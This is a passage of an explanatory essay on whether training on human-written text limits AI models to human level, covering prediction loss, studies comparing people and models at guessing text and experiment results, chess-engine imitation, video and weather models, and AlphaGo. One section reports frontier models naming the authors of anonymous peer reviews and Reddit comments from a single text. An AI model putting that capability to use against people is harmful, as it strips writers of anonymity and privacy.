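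The proof for exact copies doesn't rule this out. It limits the score of the answers a model gives while copying its experts, but copying them well may require more knowledge than any one of them has. This model can subtract correctly, but it still writes "26" when predicting the child's answer.

Suppose 500 of the thousand writers who named Australia's capital are Australian, and 480 of these write "Canberra", compared with 120 of the other 500. In both groups, the wrong answers split three to one between Sydney and Melbourne. The lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.90 if it can't tell the groups apart, and 0.58 if it can recognise the Australians from the preceding text. Knowing more about the writers therefore lowers the loss, even though answering more accurately than they did raised it in the original example.

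### Days of work in one pass

People often spend hours or days on a text. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle, which a person may spend an hour writing, while training rewards a model for predicting each word immediately. The network computes each prediction by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, so it has the same few steps for every token, whereas the writer could have stopped for an afternoon between two words. Kulveit points out that some people can improvise rap, but nobody improvises a proof that took a month to find.

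Published texts also usually leave out the drafts and dead ends, so the model has to predict the next line without them. Training therefore rewards shortcuts to results that took people a long time to reach. There may not always be a shortcut, though. Some calculations need more steps than the network has layers, and training can't fit them into one pass. A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, as with the two-hop questions, but most of the texts it learns from don't include those steps.

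### What follows for the cap

Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of a GPT model is harder than being a human. Answering the argument for the cap requires only the narrower claim that a model that predicts as well as a person can still lower its loss by predicting better, so training keeps rewarding improvement past human ability. One commenter said the hash example changed the minds of skilled Google engineers who had thought that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is only human-level intelligence.

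Kulveit accepts the narrower claim but thinks the comparison with being a human is confused, because it compares a task with a level of ability. Human brains have a similar task, since they learn partly by predicting their next sensory input. (Scott Alexander describes this theory, called predictive coding, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.) Predicting sensory input perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, a friend of Kulveit's analysed data for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, and this work required predicting the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions.

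A 2024 review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accuses Yudkowsky of claiming that predicting text is a harder task than being a human, then defending a weaker claim. In the comments, he argues only that being a human isn't enough to do the model's task. Another commenter says that this is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, but that many people get it wrong.

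If so, the argument is less remarkable than it sounds, but it is still evidence against a cap at human level. Nobody expects a chess program to stop improving at its programmers' level. The examples show that imitation requires more than human skill, so it isn't the exception that the case for the cap assumed.

### An incentive is not an ability

Training can reward an ability that no network will ever have. Kulveit notes that people would also gain a lot from predicting lottery numbers, but we can't infer much about them from that. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance, and it would be silly to call it impressive because the game is so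 hard. Christiano thinks the same applies to GPT-4, which was nowhere near predicting text perfectly. He guesses that matching its loss is much easier than doing what a human does at a human level.

A real network has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose a corpus the size of Olmo 3's contains a million hashes, each followed by the word that was hashed. If each of those words adds 20 units to the total loss and an ordinary token adds 2, cracking every hash would lower the total by less than two parts in a million. That is a reduction, but such a small one that a network would learn almost anything else first.

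Christiano also asks whether a model reasons in its own way to predict what a person will say, or reasons well only because it copies the steps people take. He suggests asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict a person's step-by-step thoughts about it. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expects a near-perfect predictor to have little use for the human steps, but he also expects AI to transform the world well before such a predictor exists. So even if training rewards surpassing people, a model may depend heavily on their methods for a long time.

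One commenter expects Stockfish to easily beat a future GPT trained only on human chess games, because the GPT would use its capacity to model how champions think. Brandes expects much the same of AlphaZero. Tom Shlomi replies that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner before the moves, Shlomi thinks a user could get superhuman play from a good enough predictor by beginning a record with "White wins".

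This would help less than it seems to. Suppose players choose a safe move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a brilliant sacrifice 10% of the time and win 90% of those. Among the games White won, the sacrifice's share is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

Naming the winner in the prompt raises the probability of the sacrifice from 10% to 17%, but at low temperature the model would still play the safe move. To get these percentages right, though, the model has to estimate how often each move leads to a win, which a strong player also needs to know.

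A model that predicts single tokens well may also still write poor long texts. During imitation training, the model continues what people wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. Yann LeCun has argued that such errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong and the model never recovers, 37% of 100-token answers stay correct, but only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens does. Current chatbots often do correct their mistakes, although developers train them to do so with methods that go beyond imitation.

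### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people do the same task as a language model. On a website, 60 participants saw a passage from a collection of web pages and guessed the next token. The site then showed them the correct token and asked them to guess the one after it. They made 18,530 guesses in all.

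The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are awkward for people to predict because many are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They aren't sure why. People may have struggled with the fragments, but leaving them out also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

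The most likely token is only part of what a model predicts, so the researchers also tried to measure people's perplexity. This is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, like the 8.4 tokens in the first example of a loss calculation. Nobody can give a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Write $h(y|c)$ for the probability that a person gives to the correct token $y$ after the text $c$. Since a person's probabilities add up to 1,

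$$h(y|c) = \left(\sum_{x} \frac{h(x|c)}{h(y|c)}\right)^{-1}.$$

If someone thinks Sydney is half as likely as Canberra, and Melbourne a sixth as likely, the likelihoods relative to Canberra's add up to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac53$, so their probability for Canberra must be 0.6. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers had a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, propose likely alternatives, and corrected for how often it would propose each one. The 54 participants saw the real next token beside a proposed one and chose from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

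People also did worse than the small GPT-2 by this measure, but the evidence is weaker. Some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and people are generally bad at putting exact probabilities on things, so their perplexity may reflect these problems as much as how well they predict language. However, the method tends to underestimate everyone's loss, which may have made the participants look better than they were.

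### Predicting better than readers do

Both games measure deliberate guesses, but readers also have expectations they aren't aware of, and these affect how long their eyes rest on a word. Reading times therefore give another way to compare people with models. Researchers take the negative log of the model's probability for each word, the quantity that the loss averages, and check how well it explains the time people spend on that word.

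Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Since then, the relationship has reversed. Oh and Linzen confirmed this by testing a range of models on records of how quickly people pressed a key to reveal the next word of a story or article, and on the eye movements of people reading newspaper editorials. In both data sets, models that predicted text better explained reading times better up to a point, then worse. Oh and Linzen conclude that current models predict words much better than human readers can.

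They offer two explanations. One is that models retain much more of their training text than people retain of what they read. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew this or have forgotten it. One analysis of reading times found that proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, and that the mismatch was worse for larger models. In a study by Oh and William Schuler, models' predictions fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, roughly one three-thousandth of Olmo 3's main corpus. Some training on physics and biology textbooks helps a model match readers who know those subjects, but too much makes the match worse.

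The other explanation is that models retain almost everything in the text they are processing. When a passage comes up again, a model can give nearly every word a probability close to 1, while people recall it only partly. People also lose track of which animal did what in sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which give models much less trouble. *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, from the US National Science Foundation, reports that models predict people's response to an unexpected word well but are much worse at explaining what happens when readers get confused and go back.

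Oh and Linzen call the evidence for both explanations preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts rather than from experiments that vary what readers know or have to remember. They suggest timing people as they read facts about real people and places, then asking which facts they already knew. If the explanations are right, these models predict text better than readers mostly because they have better memories. That is enough to pass human level at predicting text, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

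### Recognising the writer

The Canberra calculation assumed that a model could infer something about the writer, and current models can often identify the writer by name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked for the author's name, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples.

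One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. Its success depended heavily on how much the person had written or how well known they were:

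| Writer | Texts whose author Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction author with no page on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The subject of a text reveals a lot about who wrote it, but not everything. For 34 new research papers, the researchers gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords and asked for two people who work on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model read the full text and was asked who wrote it. The models' explanations also include personal traits. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the writer of one journal review,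 citing the reviewer's specialist reading of a puzzle in happiness research, the British spelling and the "faintly non-native syntax", though a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

Most of this ability seems to come from memory of particular people. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar each reviewer's name was. It had identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated unknown. Thinking for longer helped most with people it rated a little familiar. On Reddit, its accuracy for such accounts rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest.

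The same knowledge helps with imitation. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of 565 Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then had it guess who wrote them. It recognised its imitations of 74 of the 166 users whom it had called familiar and identified from real comments, but none of its imitations of the 149 whom it had neither called familiar nor identified. These models have all had training beyond imitation, but how well they recognise a person depends on how much that person has published, which suggests that they learned to recognise people by predicting their writing.

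Unlike Desai and colleagues, Gloire and Mitra (2026) compared people with a model on the same task, in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*. They showed 20 graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers each, with five possible authors for each paper. The researchers ranked the true author first 11% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so 42% of the time.

Gloire and Mitra describe this as a nearly fourfold improvement, but random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers scored below that, which a lack of skill alone can't explain. They may have been unlucky, with only 100 judgements, or the wrong candidates may have looked more plausible than the true author. The model did about twice as well as chance, which is still a clear result from only a title and abstract. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang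 and Zhang, 2026) also reports high accuracy on news articles, using a system that combines a language model with statistics about writing style.

### Superhuman prediction and everything else

GPT-Neo-125M beat every participant in the guessing game but was weak at nearly everything else and could hardly write a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that coherent writing only requires finding one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones. A model therefore also has to learn many details that don't affect whether people find a text coherent.

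The loss also counts every token equally, regardless of how much people care about it. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, a model that learns to do this reasoning and raises its probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers its total loss over the thousand tokens by 2.2. Reducing the loss on every token by just 0.1 would lower the total by 100. A small network can therefore become better than people at prediction by learning names, set phrases and punctuation, while its reasoning is still poor.

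As these easier gains run out, the rare difficult tokens make up more of the loss that a model can still remove. This is a reason to expect reasoning to improve as the loss keeps falling, but reasoning may take much longer to reach human level than prediction did. The smallest version of GPT-2, which came out in 2019, beat people in the perplexity game. Four years later, Yudkowsky still considered GPT-4 less smart than a human in many ways.

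## Text, images and video whose content no person decided

The proof for exact copies doesn't require a model's best source to be a person. Nardo relies on the same point to argue against a human-level cap in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* To predict internet text perfectly, an AI would have to model everything that caused it, including the people who typed it and the things they were describing. Nardo suggests imagining that the entire universe wrote the internet, and that humans are "just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

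For example, suppose people have posted many games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself. Stockfish is far stronger than any human, so a model with superhuman chess ability would predict these games better than one without it. To test whether a model has learned to play like Stockfish, a user could give it a heading saying that Stockfish is playing itself, add the moves so far, and play whatever move the model predicts next. Without the heading, a model that has also read many human games might predict the move a human would make.

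Nardo claims only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out a language model learning superhuman chess this way. The network may still not be capable of it.

What a model can learn depends on what all its data shows together, which may be more than anyone who produced it knew. A thousand lost tourists might each wander for hours, but their combined GPS tracks would show which streets connect, and therefore the quickest way from the station to the cathedral, even if nobody took it. A model would need something like a street map to predict the tracks well. It would still continue each track the way a lost tourist would, so getting the quickest route out of it would take some extra work.

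But some of what people copy down from the world is unpredictable. Commenters on Nardo's post add the results sections of scientific papers and records of stock prices as examples of text that is hard to predict. Much of a day's movement in stock prices comes from news that isn't in the preceding text, and no model can remove that part of the loss. A model has more room to improve on results sections, because the description of an experiment often contains clues to how it will turn out.

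### Doctors who only write down what happens

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates the argument with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are seeing patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes down both symptoms. The doctor needs only a thermometer to record the fever, but predicting it requires some knowledge of the disease.

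Suppose half of the patients have handled bats, and 90% of these develop a fever, compared with 10% of the others. No doctor has noticed the connection. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of fever has an average loss of 0.69 on that part of the record. A model that takes contact with bats into account has a loss of 0.33. Training therefore rewards a model for finding a connection that the doctors missed.

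Counting alone would find this one. But if each record contains 20 yes-or-no facts about the patient, there are over a million possible combinations, and most will never appear in 10,000 records. To predict what happens to the next patient, a model has to learn which facts matter and how they interact. A correct theory of the disease would give the best predictions, since it also covers combinations that no doctor has seen.

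As with the hashes, this argument is about what training rewards. A model may not learn the theory, because a few thousand case histories contribute almost nothing to the total loss on a large corpus. Even if it did, it might not state the theory. A model that imitates the doctors would answer that nobody knows what causes the disease. A user would have to get the information indirectly, for example by having the model continue two invented case histories that differ only in whether the patient had handled bats.

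This method can give badly wrong answers about treatments. Suppose half of severe cases die without a drug and 30% die with it, while only 5% of mild cases die. The doctors give the drug to all the severe cases and none of the mild ones, but don't record how ill each patient looked. In the records, 30% of treated patients die and 5% of untreated ones do. A perfect predictor would predict a higher death rate with the drug, even though the drug saves lives. To find out whether the drug works, somebody has to give it to patients chosen at random and withhold it from the rest. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that a system needs to run experiments, at least where nobody has run the right one yet.

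### Predicting the results of neuroscience papers

Scientists run experiments because they don't know the results in advance, so predicting results is a good test of whether a model can exceed the people who wrote its training text. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built such a test, BrainBench, from 200 abstracts that appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract.

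The researchers gave the test to 171 neuroscientists, who judged about six pairs each, and to 15 language models. They counted a model as choosing the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the one to which it assigned the higher probability. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63.4%. Even the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a given item were right only 66.2% of the time.

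Base models did about three percentage points better than the same models after further training for conversation, so the models' advantage over human experts can't have come from that later training.

The researchers also checked whether the models had seen the papers before. They found no signs of memorization, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, ruled out prior exposure more directly by training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and a version with 774 million parameters beat them. The training text was 1.3 billion tokens, about one and a half lifetimes of reading. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on neuroscience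 text in reverse order also did well, so what they learn from the literature doesn't depend on reading it in the order a person would.

Odd wording in the altered abstracts can't explain most of the result, because the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, without the background and methods. But researchers write the opening of an abstract after they know how the experiment came out, and they may emphasise whatever turned out to matter. Some of the models' success could come from picking up these hints, though the neuroscientists saw the same hints and got less out of them.

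Luo, Rechardt and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience results means combining many weak, noisy signals from different parts of the literature. If so, models do well on BrainBench partly through the pooling described in earlier sections, and much of what they pool comes from experiments. The researchers also suggest that a result a model predicts confidently may be only an incremental advance. A model could therefore do very well on BrainBench and still miss the few results that change the field.

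### Experiments in other fields

Researchers have since made similar comparisons in other fields. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. Many require a number or a description instead of a choice between two options. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used questions about which of two AI research ideas had worked better, and *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used questions about which of two versions of a web page had done better when a company tried both on its visitors. *Edustories* (2026) used teachers' accounts of classroom problems, with questions about whether the teacher's solution had worked.

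| What they predicted | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Results in physics, chemistry and biology | about 20% | 14% to 26% |
| The better of two AI research ideas | 49% (vote of five experts) | 64% |
| The better of two web pages | 49% | near chance |
| Whether a teacher's solution worked | 57% to 64% | 46% to 58% |

The models' lead on AI research ideas is less certain than it looks. The test had only 45 pairs of ideas, of which the system got 29 right and the vote got 22. The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have got 27.

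In the natural sciences, the best models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but the experts had a much better idea of when they were right. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% however predictable they rated the result. On BrainBench, models were more accurate when they were more confident. One possible reason for the difference is that BrainBench measured confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence. A model's probabilities may contain useful information that its ratings don't reflect. The models in *SciPredict*, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also several versions old.

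The web pages show what happens when a corpus contains people's opinions about a subject but few of the facts. Companies seldom publish the results of these tests, but advice on designing web pages is common. The experts mostly agreed with each other, yet a vote of 15 of them got only 24 out of 50 right. Their errors overlapped so much that the 15 were equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. The models had the same mistaken ideas about what works. They did learn something useful, since a model did better than chance when it could skip the half of the tests it was least sure about.

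Models have done better at predicting social experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments in the United States with 119,330 participants. These experiments typically show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. The researchers had GPT-4 play the part of many different Americans responding to each message, and calculated the difference between the groups from the simulated answers. For 469 effects, the predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. The predictions remained accurate for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's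 training data ended, but they systematically exaggerated the size of the effects.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

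Thousands of people together determined the results of these experiments, but each participant knew only their own answer. A model that imitates many kinds of people well can estimate the combined result, so imitation alone gives it knowledge that the people it imitates lack. So far, models doing this have matched groups of forecasters but not clearly beaten them.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models. The researchers had AI models propose changes to programs for tasks such as recognising dog breeds, ran the changed programs, and measured 269 outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the code and the proposed change, and 82% of the time it correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in how much the scores changed. All five models underestimated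 the large changes, and accuracy varied a lot between tasks. The researchers calculate that running only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would on average achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea. No people took this test, and all five models have had training beyond imitation, so the test can't show whether imitation alone exceeds human level.

### Copying a chess engine

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to a direct test of Nardo's chess example. The researchers took 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates would have taken more than 24 years without running many copies of Stockfish at once. They then trained networks to predict the estimates. To play a game, a program chooses the legal move for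 which the network predicts the highest chance of winning. Unlike Stockfish, it doesn't look ahead.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it was rated only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. The human opponents may have resigned lost positions that a program would have played on, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional blunders. When the network was winning overwhelmingly, it tended to dither, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its best moves.

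The positions came from ordinary human games, as ChessFormer's did, but the estimates came from an engine. Badanin gave ChessFormer 1500 a rating of 1733 and, on the same scale, puts a group of strong recent models that includes these networks between 2230 and 2580. Network size can't explain the difference, because even the smallest network that Ruoss and colleagues rated, with 9 million parameters to ChessFormer's 50 million, reached 2054 against other programs. But that network also had the advantages of receiving the current position directly and being limited to legal moves.

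The copy stayed well below Stockfish, and Ruoss and colleagues don't expect this kind of training to produce a model much better than its source. The proof for exact copies suggests the same. But Stockfish was already superhuman, so a model limited to its level could still beat people.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined what a copy learns by testing it on unfamiliar positions. They trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move. First, they removed every position that can occur only after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions like these and on stranger ones:

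| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

A shuffled starting position has many good moves, so the 23% is misleadingly low. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves there 89% of the time, but only 14% of the time with the crowd of knights. Its knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its strategy did. Stockfish can search the possible moves in any legal position, but the network learned an approximation that works best in positions like those in its training data.

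### What determines the pixels

A photographer decides where to point the camera and when to press the button, but the light and the objects in front of the camera determine nearly everything in the picture. A photo of a street may show the angle of the sun, the species of the trees and the rust on a railing, even if the photographer noticed none of them.

Sound recordings also capture things that nobody intended. In many places, mains electricity adds a faint hum to recordings. The hum's pitch varies slightly as supply and demand change, and it varies in the same way across the whole grid. Forensic analysts can sometimes date a recording by comparing its hum with the grid's logs.

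One way to train a network on pictures is to hide part of each picture and have the network fill it in. Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook showed in 2021 that this works well even with three quarters of the picture hidden. If the hidden part contains a lamp post's shadow, the network can predict it better by inferring from other shadows where the sun is. The network can improve its predictions by learning any regular connection between the visible and hidden parts, including connections people don't know about.

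Knowing how things move helps a network predict the next frame of a video. If it has learned how a thrown ball curves, it can predict where the ball will be, and if it has learned that glass is brittle, it can predict that a dropped bottle will break. But most of each frame looks the same as the one before, so a network can get most pixels right by copying them. Errors about physics therefore make up a small part of the loss, as errors in difficult reasoning do for text.

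The way the loss measures errors also matters. Suppose a ball is balanced on a ridge and will roll left or right with equal probability. If training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best prediction is two half-transparent balls, one on each side, which never happens. Flow matching avoids this because a network trained with it can generate one outcome or the other. Meta's V-JEPA avoids it by predicting a compressed description of the hidden part of a video instead of its pixels.

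This sort of prediction has worked very well for weather. In 2023, Rémi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. Meteorologists prepared the data, partly using their own physical models, but nobody decided what the weather would be. From two maps of the atmosphere six hours apart, GraphCast predicts the next map, then repeats the process with its own predictions to forecast ten days ahead. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the 1,380 measures the researchers compared. That system relies on equations and supercomputers that people had refined over decades.

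### What doctors couldn't see

Eye doctors have examined photographs of the retina for more than a century without being able to tell men's from women's. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network trained on photographs from more than 280,000 patients could. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which 97% of the time. It could also estimate a patient's age with an average error of about three years.

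The researchers labelled each photograph with the patient's sex and age from medical records, so this was not imitation training. The result shows that the photographs contain this information, but not that a network would learn to find it by predicting pictures. If the blood vessels in one part of the retina differ slightly between men and women, knowing the patient's sex would help a network fill in a hidden patch there, but the benefit may be too small for the network to learn to identify sex.

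A later project suggests that a network does learn some medically useful information through prediction. In 2023, Yukun Zhou and colleagues described RETFound, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. They then trained it further on labelled images, and it learned to detect several diseases from fewer examples than comparable networks needed. The labels were still necessary to connect what it had learned with the names of the diseases.

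A similar combination of training worked for recognising places. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street somewhere in the world and guess where it is. In 2023, Lukas Haas and colleagues at Stanford built a system called PIGEON to do this. They started with a network that had learned to match pictures with captions, then trained it on street images labelled with their locations. More than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the right place, and it won a six-match series against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professional players.

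Expert players see the same images and learn to recognise bollards, soil colours and road markings. PIGEON's advantage probably comes from having learned very many weak clues like these. Most of them were never in any player's guidebook, and the labels came from coordinates that equipment had recorded. But PIGEON is superhuman at only a single task, and training with labels again helped to produce that ability.

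### Physics and planning in video models

Video models have been far worse at predicting ordinary physics than GraphCast was at predicting the weather. Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical scenarios, such as objects falling or liquids mixing, and had video models continue each one from its opening footage. They filmed each scenario twice and set the score so that 100% meant matching the real event as closely as the two recordings matched each other. The best model scored less than 30%. OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking videos but scored lowest on physics, so a video can look convincing without being a good prediction.

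Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance studied the reasons in 2024, using simulated videos of simple moving shapes. Their models predicted the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos, but made much larger errors outside it. The models seemed to follow the most similar training example instead of a general law. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements, but not with speeds outside the training range.

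Predicting compressed descriptions of video instead of pixels may help a model learn what is physically possible. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) showed V-JEPA, which predicts such descriptions, pairs of videos in which one was impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. On one standard test, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while a model that predicted pixels was close to chance. Babies react to some of these events within their first year, so this result is not evidence against a human-level limit.

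Video models can also do some planning. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the video model Veo 3 a picture of a small maze and asked for a video of a square moving through it to the goal. Given ten attempts at each maze, Veo 3 solved 78%, compared with 14% for the previous version, Veo 2. Mazes of this size are easy for people. The results from 2025 show video models rapidly approaching human abilities in everyday physics and planning, but don't show them exceeding those abilities.

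### What demonstrations add

Many videos show people doing things they would struggle to put into words. A potter may write "press gently", but a video shows how the hands move and what happens to the clay. Text seldom describes skilled movements in enough detail for someone to copy them.

A recording usually doesn't include the actions themselves, such as the force of the potter's fingers. In 2022, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to infer the actions of people playing the video game Minecraft. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and trained the network to infer these from the picture. They then used it to label 70,000 hours of ordinary gameplay videos and trained a second network to imitate the players. The second network learned to chop down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a practised player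 about a minute.

The argument for a cap also applies to the potter's movements, because a person chose them. Training a model to predict those movements pushes it towards the potter's skill, mistakes included. But the potter didn't choose how the clay would respond, and a video of a collapsing pot contains as much information about clay as one of a perfect vase. A model trained on videos of thousands of potters failing in different ways could in principle predict better than any of them which movements lead to a collapse. To use that knowledge, it would have to choose movements by their predicted results instead of copying the ones potters are most likely to make.

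### What a record leaves out

People choose what to record, even when they don't control the outcome. Journals prefer positive results, so a model trained on papers learns to predict what gets published, not quite what happens in laboratories. BrainBench can't measure the difference because all its correct answers come from published abstracts. Video can mislead a model in similar ways, since film-makers add sound to explosions in space and few people post videos of a cup sitting safely on a table.

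The classroom cases may be an example of this. A teacher's account covers what the teacher noticed and thought relevant, and leaves out years of knowing the pupils. Experienced teachers reading it can fill in some of the gaps from their own classes, which may be why they predicted the outcomes better than the models did.

Recordings can also be too coarse to show how something happens. A cup that falls from one metre hits the floor after 0.45 seconds. Emu3.5's developers kept about one frame every four seconds, so a typical fall would appear only as a cup on the table in one frame and pieces on the floor in the next. A model could learn from these frames that falling cups break, but not how they accelerate. Video at 30 frames a second would include about 13 frames of the fall, but it still couldn't show how cracks spread through the china, because that takes a tiny fraction of a second.

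When records aren't detailed enough to distinguish two theories, a model can't learn which is true by getting better at predicting those records. Kepler abandoned circular orbits because the best one he could find for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's measurements by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the Moon. Earlier astronomers' measurements were often off by ten arcminutes or more. A model trained on those older measurements could have predicted them about as well with circles as with ellipses, so training would have done little to steer it toward the correct shape.

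## What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

The proof for exact copies assumes that no other training follows imitation. Every leading model today is trained further, and these models are well past human level at some tasks, such as proving new theorems and naming the writers of anonymous peer reviews. No person took the peer-review test, but it is hard to imagine anyone coming close to Claude Fable 5.2.

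These results show that whole systems can exceed human level, at least on single tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about what imitation alone can do. Fable 5.2 seems to recognise writers mostly from memory, which comes from imitation. But thinking for longer also helped, and models learn to use long thinking well mainly through reinforcement learning. For the mathematics results, nobody outside the companies can say how much each training stage contributed.

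To measure what reinforcement learning adds, researchers have to test the same model before and after it. Leading developers rarely publish test results for their base models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller open models. The board game Go provides an older and cleaner comparison.

### Go with and without human games

According to Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, AlphaGo's developers first taught it to copy the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

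AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, trained without any human games. It started with only the rules and placed stones at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had won 60 games in a row against professionals online.

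DeepMind also trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's purely to predict experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

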